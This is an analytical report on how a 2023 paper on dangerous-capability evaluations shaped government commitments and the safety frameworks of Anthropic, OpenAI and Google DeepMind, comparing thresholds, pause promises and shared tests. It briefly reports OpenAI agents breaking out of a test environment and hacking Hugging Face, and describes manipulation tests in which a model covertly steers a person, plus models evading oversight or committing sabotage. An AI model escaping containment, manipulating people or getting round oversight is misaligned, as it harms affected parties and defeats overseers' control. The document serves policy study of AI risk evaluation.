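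The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises. Those about particular models apply only to generative models more powerful than those then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies would have internal and external testers red-team every major release of such models. The testers would give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems through tools, and whether a model can "self-replicate". Companies would also protect unreleased weights and publish the results of their safety tests, including tests for "dangerous capabilities" where it was responsible to disclose them.

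The commitments cite nothing, so the paper's absence means little. Their wording is only slightly more informative. "Dangerous capabilities" is the paper's phrase, and the exception for results too risky to publish fits its warning about publicity. But OpenAI staff had used the phrase for their workshop in February 2023, and Barnes had already raised the concern about publicity in her talk. The paper calls a model's ability to spread by itself "self-proliferation", a term the commitments do not use. Three of the paper's nine capabilities appear in the commitments' list, and either ARC or OpenAI's red teamers had tested GPT-4 for each of them.

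The commitments also contain no thresholds and no promise to pause, the features that distinguish a safety framework from a testing programme. A company could find that its new model was able to copy itself, report this, release the model anyway, and still have met its commitments.

### Britain's guide to safety policies

Britain went further that autumn while preparing to host the AI Safety Summit. In September its technology secretary asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, and the companies published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, six of which came from the White House commitments. The first area listed, "responsible capability scaling", was not among those six. Its name closely resembles that of the responsible scaling policies that Anthropic and ARC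 Evals had described that September.

On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to what a good answer might contain. The guide collected practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society were considering, and the government stressed that it was not imposing any of them.

In the chapter on responsible capability scaling, the government suggested that developers set "risk thresholds" in advance, specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had reached one. A developer would commit to particular safeguards at each threshold and set lower buffer thresholds to keep models from overshooting. It would also prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, for instance by warning customers that they might lose access. Anthropic's policy already included safeguards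 matched to thresholds, a buffer and a commitment to pause, while the 2023 paper included neither a buffer nor safeguards tied to thresholds.

The chapter on model evaluations is much closer to the paper. It recommends these steps:

- Before training, test earlier or similar models to see how dangerous capabilities grow with size.
- During training, test at checkpoints fixed in advance, and use the results to decide whether to pause or adjust.
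- Before release, test the finished model extensively.
- After release, test at regular intervals, especially after a major update.

This is the paper's workflow in the same order. In another chapter, the government warned that publishing detailed techniques for eliciting dangerous capabilities could do harm, one of the hazards Shevlane and colleagues had described.

One match in wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. The government defined controllability issues as "propensities to apply their capabilities" in ways that neither a model's users nor its developers want. Shevlane and colleagues describe alignment evaluations in their abstract as tests of "the propensity of models to apply their capabilities for harm". That idea can be expressed in many ways, so the similar wording is better evidence of borrowing than a shared round number. The government also separated these tests from capability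 tests, as the paper does, and noted in a footnote that controllability is sometimes called "alignment".

Some of the chapter probably came from ARC. The UK government wanted outside evaluators to be able to fine-tune a model, because they cannot otherwise judge what would happen if it spread widely. ARC had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model, and the government thanked ARC for its help with the guide.

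The guide does not cite the 2023 paper, but it has only seven footnotes, five of which refer to outside documents. One of these cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and others. Anderljung had also co-written the 2023 paper, so officials had evidently come across this group's work.

### The paper's authors and the British government

The people involved provide a clearer link than the footnotes. The guide's acknowledgements name nine organisations, and three of them (ARC, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) had between them employed four of the paper's authors. One of the four, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, co-wrote *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop that the centre and RAND Europe organised on 12 September to inform the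 government before the summit.

Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, also authors of the paper, reviewed *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit. Jade Leung, one of the paper's two authors from OpenAI, joined the government. According to a 2024 progress report from Britain's AI Safety Institute, which announced Leung's appointment as chief technology officer, Leung arrived there in October 2023, the month the guide came out. Leung is therefore less likely to have shaped the final text of OpenAI's framework, which the company published two months later.

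Any of these people could have brought the paper's ideas into government, but they also had other ideas to bring, such as Christiano's responsible scaling policies and Anderljung's work on regulation. Officials who consulted this group would have heard about thresholds and safeguards as well as the paper's workflow.

In the discussion paper, published in October 2023, the UK government also described safety testing of frontier AI as "ad-hoc", with no established standards or engineering best practices. This suggests that the laboratories had not yet agreed on how to test. The government added that a company might hesitate to commit to strict standards on its own, for fear of being put at a disadvantage. That is a reason for governments to seek the same commitment from many companies at once, as Britain and South Korea did seven months later.

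### Seoul, the EU code and California's law

On 21 May 2024, three days short of a year after the paper appeared, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents).

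The companies also agreed that their frameworks would set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how they had chosen them. They would monitor how close a model was to reaching a threshold and describe how their safeguards kept risks below it. If no safeguard could do so, they would not develop or release the model. On the same occasion, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

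The Seoul text repeats all eight White House promises, several almost word for word, as current best practice. Its definition of frontier AI, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, comes from the British guide. Shevlane and colleagues had used a broader definition that also covered models close to the most advanced. The Seoul text contains neither the phrase "dangerous capability" nor any citations, although AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes.

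By 2025 the same structure had entered law. Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. As quoted by METR, the code commits signatories to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. These frameworks must explain how the developers define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the law allows for several tiers.

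Statutes and codes rarely cite research papers, so shared terms are a better check than citations for the 2023 paper's influence on the EU code and the California provision. The EU code uses some of the paper's vocabulary. It describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and its tiers may take account of a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities. But the distinction between capabilities and propensities had been in wide use for two years by then, and the drafters could have taken it from several places, including the British guide. The 2023 paper has no tiers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both had them by the end of 2023. A legislator in 2025 could have written the California provision by describing what companies already published.

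### What the nine companies wrote

In August 2024 METR reported that three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit. They were also the only signatories with authors on the paper. A random choice of three signatories would have had a 1 in 560 chance of picking exactly these three.

So coincidence is a poor explanation for why companies with an author on the paper tended to act early. This pattern still doesn't show that the paper influenced them, since the same worry about extreme risks could have led them both to contribute an author and to act early.

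The companies with no author on the paper published their frameworks after the Seoul summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, nine of them from these companies. Seven of the nine had signed the commitments in Seoul: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati technology group G42. The other two are the chip maker NVIDIA and Magic, which builds models that write code. METR counts four later signatories, and its two lists are consistent only if Magic and NVIDIA are among them.

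In December 2025 METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The right-hand column separates out the companies without an author.

| Element | All twelve frameworks | The nine without an author |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 | 9 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
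| Conditions for halting release | 9 | 6 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | 4 |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contain all nine elements. The other nine companies have 62 of a possible 81, about 77%. Excluding the three elements that every framework contains, those nine companies have 35 of 54, or 65%.

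The average hides large differences between them.

| Company | Elements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 each | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting release, elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting release, elicitation, timing of tests |
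| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting release, halting development, elicitation, timing of tests |

Microsoft, Meta and G42 therefore reached the full form without an author on the paper. Microsoft is the weakest example, since its chief scientific officer commented on a draft and the company had shared a safety board with OpenAI. Meta and G42 had no known connection of this kind.

The wording of the later frameworks suggests which earlier documents companies drew on. In the passages that METR quotes, Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the four levels that OpenAI had introduced in December 2023. For weapons, Microsoft's medium level involves helping an expert with a known threat, and its high level involves helping an expert with a new threat or someone with moderate skill with a known one. OpenAI's definitions were nearly the same. Amazon's term "Critical Capability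 Thresholds" is close to Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". Magic lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a phrase that OpenAI and the British government had both used in October 2023.

The paper's own list of capabilities had little visible influence on these companies' frameworks. Eight of the nine companies cover biological or chemical weapons, and eight cover cyberattacks if Cohere's concern with malware counts. These are the two dangers the White House commitments mentioned first. Only NVIDIA lists persuasion. In METR's summary, none of the nine has a category for deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning or situational awareness, although a broad category such as xAI's "loss of control" could include some of them.

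### How far to trust the count

The first three companies' perfect score is an artefact, because METR drew up its list in August 2024 from what their frameworks had in common. Each framework therefore contained every element from the start, and the companies could have lost a point only by dropping an element from a later version. So the gap between 27 of 27 and 62 of 81 can't show that companies with authors on the paper wrote more complete frameworks.

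A list drawn from other frameworks would have produced a different ranking. For example, Cohere and NVIDIA both cover unlawful discrimination, but Anthropic's framework, as METR summarises it, does not. Anthropic would have scored one point lower on a list based on those two companies' frameworks.

METR also has an interest in the outcome. It says it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it has published example frameworks that companies can adapt, and it offers to help developers who are considering one. Companies that accepted the help would probably score well on METR's list. METR does not say which companies did, so some of the resemblance among the nine may be its own work. That would be a shared influence after Seoul that had little to do with the paper.

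The count also leaves out companies that published nothing. METR names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If these eight scored zero, the total for companies without an author would fall to 62 of 153, or 41%. The promise to governments led many companies to publish frameworks, but some still had none after the deadline they had accepted, the French summit in February 2025.

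Finally, METR recorded whether a framework included an element, so a vague version earns the same mark as a precise one. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both have its mark for capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an independent comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, examined how companies define their thresholds more closely. It noted that Anthropic had not explained how it set its thresholds for weapons and was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic keeps a list of specific capabilities that would call for stronger protections, but shares it only with selected organisations. The institute found that OpenAI's thresholds are qualitative descriptions of what a model might help someone do.

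### Did the commitments carry the paper's ideas?

The nine companies acted later than those with an author on the paper, and their frameworks match less closely. Both differences would be expected if the paper had influenced its authors' employers, but the closer match is built into METR's list, and the delay has a simpler explanation, since seven of the nine promised a framework only in May 2024. By then three frameworks had been published, and the wording of Microsoft's and Amazon's suggests that some of the companies copied them.

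A defender of the paper could reply that it influenced the nine companies through governments. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers write internal policies and that governments build the tests into their rules. Within five months the British government published a guide that included the paper's workflow, and within a year it helped persuade sixteen companies to promise safety frameworks. If so, a company like G42 could have followed the paper's advice without anyone there having read it.

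The first half of this is plausible. The British guide's chapter on evaluations puts its steps in the same order as the paper and shares at least one unusual phrase with it, and people who wrote the paper were advising officials at the time. ARC's staff held many of the same views and could have supplied some of the steps, but the wording of the definition suggests that the paper was the source.

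The second half is weaker, because the Seoul commitments took little from that chapter. They mostly cover thresholds, safeguards matched to them, and what a company does when the safeguards fall short. The British guide covers these in its chapter on responsible capability scaling, which follows the approach of Anthropic and ARC Evals. The Seoul text also includes testing provisions, such as assessing models before and during training and using outside evaluators, but they are general enough to have come from almost anyone in the field.

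The elements that the nine companies adopted fit this reading. The Seoul text covers eight of METR's nine elements in some form and omits only full elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues had stressed elicitation, yet fewer companies included it than any other element, though the margin is small (four companies, against five for halting development). Cost may also explain part of the pattern, since the three elements that every company adopted are easy to write down, while thorough elicitation and a halt to development are expensive. But if the paper's ideas had reached these companies through governments, its advice on how to test should have been better represented.

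The British guide would probably have described testing differently without the paper. The paper's effect on the promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul is less clear, since the White House list, Anthropic's policy and ARC Evals' proposal already contained nearly all of it.

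## Where the three frameworks agree and differ today

The three frameworks are more alike in structure than in content. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all still name a few dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and attach safeguards to those thresholds. But their thresholds differ, and since February 2026 so have their promises about stopping when a model crosses one.

### The versions in force

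Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4, its ninth version, on 8 July. The latest known version of Google DeepMind's framework is 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's current framework is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased model called Astra had later come close to the framework's highest cyber threshold. No rewritten version appears to have come out by the end of November.

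Anthropic's first policy contained more numbers than the other two companies' frameworks, but Anthropic has since removed most of them. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety buffer and the 1% budget for elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities), because it thought the science of testing could not yet support such precision. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic elicitation techniques, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the buffer.

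The same revision turned the autonomy threshold, on which ARC Evals had advised, into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests the model further but no longer automatically has to strengthen its safeguards, because the company had decided that abilities at that level didn't justify ASL-3 protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic now expects a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In this respect the policy has moved closer to the 2023 paper, which had no levels and asked for strong assurance. The change is poor evidence that the paper influenced Anthropic, which said it made the change because it had found fixed lists too rigid.

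OpenAI simplified its framework in 2025 by dropping the low and medium levels, which had played no part in how it ran the process, and keeping the high and critical levels. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI now tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It studies five others as "research categories", which have no thresholds.

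### Nine capabilities, then and now

By contrast, Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions added a level for harmful manipulation and an approach to misaligned models, which version 1.0 had left for later.

The table compares the paper's list of abilities with the first and latest versions of each company's framework. "Threshold" means the ability has its own threshold, "part" means it falls inside a broader one, and "research" means OpenAI only studies it.

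| Capability in the 2023 paper | Anthropic 2023 | Anthropic 2026 | OpenAI 2023 | OpenAI 2025 | Google DeepMind 2024 | Google DeepMind 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Part | None | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Deception | None | Part | Part | Research | None | Part |
| Persuasion and manipulation | None | None | Threshold | None | None | Threshold |
| Political strategy | None | None | Part | None | None | None |
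| Weapons acquisition | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Long-horizon planning | Part | Part | Part | Research | Part | Part |
| AI development | Part | Threshold | Part | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Situational awareness | None | Part | None | Research | None | Part |
| Self-proliferation | Threshold | None | Part | Research | Threshold | None |

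Some entries are judgement calls. For example, Google DeepMind's material on misalignment concerns models that can work out their own circumstances and get around oversight, so it counts here as partly covering both situational awareness and deception.

The three companies now agree most about weapons and AI development. They converged on AI development, which only Google DeepMind treated as a separate area at first. They have moved away from self-proliferation, the ability that ARC tested in GPT-4 and Claude. It was the strongest sign that the first frameworks shared a source, but none of the three companies now appears to have a threshold that a model would cross by copying itself. OpenAI explained that its account of how self-proliferation would cause harm was not yet mature enough.

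OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, disputes this argument and quotes the first version's critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A model like that seems capable of causing severe harm.

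Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The EU code specifies the same four risks, and it appeared two months before Google DeepMind added manipulation. Regulators may therefore now be the common source for the frameworks, as ARC was in 2023.

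The table also shows that alignment, which the paper covered, was nearly absent from the frameworks' first versions and was added later. Anthropic now has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. OpenAI asks for safeguards against a misaligned model separately from safeguards against malicious users. Shevlane and colleagues had asked for both kinds of protection in 2023, but by 2025 the British guide and the EU code had spread the same distinction and companies had seen their own models misbehave, so the paper is only one of several possible sources for these provisions.

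### One model, three cyber thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared the three companies' wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and tried to convert it into a common unit. They used Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording.

| Company | When a model crosses the line | What the line measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high | It removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | What the model can do |
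| OpenAI, critical | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm the model adds |
| Anthropic | No threshold | |

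Anthropic once planned to set a cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it said cyber abilities could pose serious risks but the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, and version 3.4 has no cyber threshold either. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, as Anterola and colleagues note, but no test result commits it to stronger safeguards.

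Anterola and colleagues thought that OpenAI's high level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm. But a model could cross one without crossing the other, and the researchers' formula for expected harm helps explain how. It multiplies the number of attacks attempted in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The harm AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

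In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on well-defended companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. A new model then automates the whole attack, and attempts rise to 3,000 with the same success rate. The model has crossed OpenAI's high level because it automates attacks on hardened targets. It has also added $200 million of expected harm, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale" to compare that with. If severe meant $1 billion, the amount of damage that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define a catastrophic risk, the model would fall well short, because attempts would have to reach 11,000 to add that much harm.

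A model could also add a lot of damage without removing a bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance. An attack with four steps, each with a 70% chance, succeeds about 24% of the time. If a model helps a human attacker a little at every step, raising each chance to 80%, the attack succeeds about 41% of the time. If such attacks already did $2 billion of damage a year, this would add about $1.4 billion a year. Yet the model would not have automated anything, and OpenAI could reasonably decide that it had removed no bottleneck.

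A harm-based line is also harder for an outsider to check. Anterola and colleagues put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion is 0.2% of the central figure, too small to show up in crime statistics. An auditor would have to estimate it with a model of attackers' behaviour, and Anterola and colleagues concede that the values in their model are their own illustrative guesses. OpenAI's line is easier to test, since testers can watch a model attack a practice network, but the result doesn't show how much damage would follow.

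Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how a company releases the model. If the factor is 1 for access through a public interface, it is lower for access limited to vetted customers and can be higher for published weights. With an invented factor of 0.1 for vetted customers, the $200 million in the first example would fall to $20 million. This adjustment is reasonable for deciding on a release but risky for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because the conditions of release don't restrict someone who steals the weights. The rule of thumb in the 2023 paper avoids this problem because it is based on the assumption that someone misuses the model.

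Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's critical level. A model like Astra would probably have triggered Google DeepMind's only cyber level if that company had built it, while Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

### Biological weapons and AI research

The thresholds for biological weapons are closer together, and all three companies have at least one.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the help achieves |
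|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" |
| OpenAI, critical | An expert, or nobody, if the model works through laboratory equipment | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | They "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
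| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale, judged in set scenarios |

OpenAI's high level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons look almost identical, but Anthropic's also includes deploying the weapon. A model that could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen, but not help spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the result would depend on how much harm the graduate was then likely to do.

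The baselines also differ. OpenAI's high level counts help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical floor for biological risk, as they had for cyberattacks, but concluded that the public evidence was too limited.

They had more success with AI research, for which they propose a minimum threshold, based on the rate of AI progress, that covers the language of all three companies. The companies' numbers still vary. One of Anthropic's two tests is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because AI is doing the research. If the inputs to AI, computing power and better algorithms combined, normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. OpenAI's critical level requires a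 generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that doubled its pace would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but could remain far below OpenAI's.

### The promise to pause

The companies' commitments diverged most clearly on pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

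Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it promised to pause anyway, with an exception only for an extreme emergency.

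Two firm commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
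- If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can.

Neither commitment covers the situation that worried Anthropic, where several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it added a reminder that it remains free to do so. The 2023 paper proposed that risk assessments should "inform (or bind)" a company's decisions, and Anthropic has moved from binding assessments to ones that mostly inform.

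OpenAI's framework is stricter at its highest level, critical. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. It can relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection. All three companies now make some allowance for one another's behaviour, a kind of convergence that "Model evaluation for extreme risks" did not call for.

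Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

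The consequences were real but did not include a long halt. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI trained Astra to resist harmful cyber requests and planned to monitor it for signs that it had bypassed its safeguards. Only a limited group would get access at first, and the company warned that the protections might sometimes block legitimate work. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% more computing. OpenAI had also paused much of its model development for two weeks, but because of the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. It restarted its largest training run four days before it designated Astra as critical.

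OpenAI set out the safeguards it would require in the same post as the designation, so it could claim to have met its own condition for continuing. But in 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level, and it seems to have designated Astra before finishing the update. OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and decided to go ahead, much as the 2023 paper had expected developers to do until governments required outside approval.

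By November both companies were holding models back. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some internal training and withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a release, but the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes from Amodei's essay is about pretraining. Anthropic had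 separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models.

Anthropic presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard, and it was not responding to an incident. But the company may have been closer to its own threshold than that suggests. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought much of the increase was due to AI itself. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but in the rate of AI progress as a whole, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. METR's estimate therefore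 doesn't establish whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model.

The first versions of the frameworks suggested that Anthropic would be bound by its policy and that OpenAI would treat a pause as a last resort. In 2026 OpenAI had the stricter text, and both companies paused, mostly for reasons their thresholds did not cover. METR's count of shared elements would probably not reflect this change, because Anthropic's two remaining commitments would still count as conditions for halting development.

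Amodei still supports the original rule but wants it to apply to all developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He proposes legislation to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Johnson, he also suggests that a federal body could decide when a pause is warranted.

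## Whether test methods moved between laboratories

A capability threshold is of little use unless someone can test a model against it, and the frameworks leave most of the detail of testing to other documents. If the laboratories had a method in common in 2023, or acquired one later, more than one of them should use some of the same tests. Two developers can test for the same danger in different ways, so a method counts as having moved from one to the other only if both use the same task, scoring rule or elicitation procedure and there is a traceable path between them, such as the second developer crediting the first.

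By this standard, a word game is the clearest example of a test that passed from one of the three companies to another. Most of the other tests the companies share came from outside organisations.

### Make-me-say

In May 2023, Make-me-say was an unfinished project led by Mary Phuong at Google DeepMind. Shevlane and colleagues described it as a game in which a language model has to get a person to say a word chosen in advance, through conversation and without the person knowing about the game. If the word were "umbrella", the model might ask about the weather and then about what the person takes to work.

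By 2024 OpenAI had a test of the same name, which it used to measure how well its o1 models could manipulate others. Inspect Evals' *MakeMeSay* documents a copy of OpenAI's game in a public library of tests that run on software from Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. One model, the manipulator, has a secret codeword, and a second model plays a human. The manipulator wins if its partner says the codeword first and then can't identify it. The manipulator breaks the rules if it says the word first.

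Two laboratories are very unlikely to have invented this game separately and given it the same name. *Persuasion & manipulation*, a page on the test-tracking site TakeOverBench, credits Google DeepMind with introducing the method and OpenAI with adapting it, but doesn't explain how OpenAI learned of it. The game could easily have reached OpenAI through Jade Leung, who worked there and co-wrote the paper that described it.

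Later users tend to attribute the game to OpenAI. Inspect Evals calls it part of OpenAI's suite, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) credits "OpenAI (2024)" for the version it adapts. These credits omit Google DeepMind's part, so missing citations elsewhere are weak evidence that a test method did not come from another laboratory.

The game changed as it moved.

| Version | The model's partner | Games behind the published score |
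|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | A person unaware of the game | No score in the 2023 paper |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Another model | 50 codewords, 32 games each |
| Inspect Evals | A model that the tester chooses | 20 codewords, one game each |
| *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, 2026 | The same model every time | 50 codewords, one game each |

Using a model in place of the person makes it practical to run the test 1,600 times. But the score depends on the partner, since a gullible one raises any manipulator's score, and TakeOverBench warns that persuading models might be qualitatively different from persuading people. OpenAI reported win rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1. TakeOverBench lists 50% for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model than GPT-4o. The difference may come from the partner, the codewords or luck. All of TakeOverBench's scores are multiples of 5%, as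 they would be if each model had played 20 games. Over 20 games, a model that truly wins 40% of the time could easily score anything from 20% to 60%.

What moved, then, was probably the task. It didn't bring a shared pass mark with it.

### From ARC Evals to Google DeepMind

Tests of self-replication have a clearer history, which begins outside the three companies. In August 2023, about ten weeks after the paper, ARC Evals published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), including Christiano. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on 12 tasks relevant to "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability that ARC had looked for in GPT-4. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on a few harder ones. The researchers warned that these results gave poor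 assurance about the next generation of models unless someone also tested those models during training.

OpenAI adopted ARC Evals' term "autonomous replication and adaptation", although two of its employees had co-written "Model evaluation for extreme risks", which called the ability "self-proliferation". Anthropic's five example tasks tested for the same ability.

Google DeepMind followed in March 2024 with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), including Dafoe and Shevlane. It is the closest thing to the set of tests proposed in the 2023 paper. The researchers tested Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and the ability to reason about themselves and their circumstances. They found no strong dangerous capabilities, but some early warning signs.

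In the persuasion tests, models chatted with paid participants, and in one test they tried to get the participants to give money away. OpenAI has a similar test, *Make Me Pay*, which Inspect Evals describes as a "con-artist" model trying to talk a second model, the "mark", out of some of its $100. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because asking for money is an obvious way to test persuasion and OpenAI's test targets a model rather than a person.

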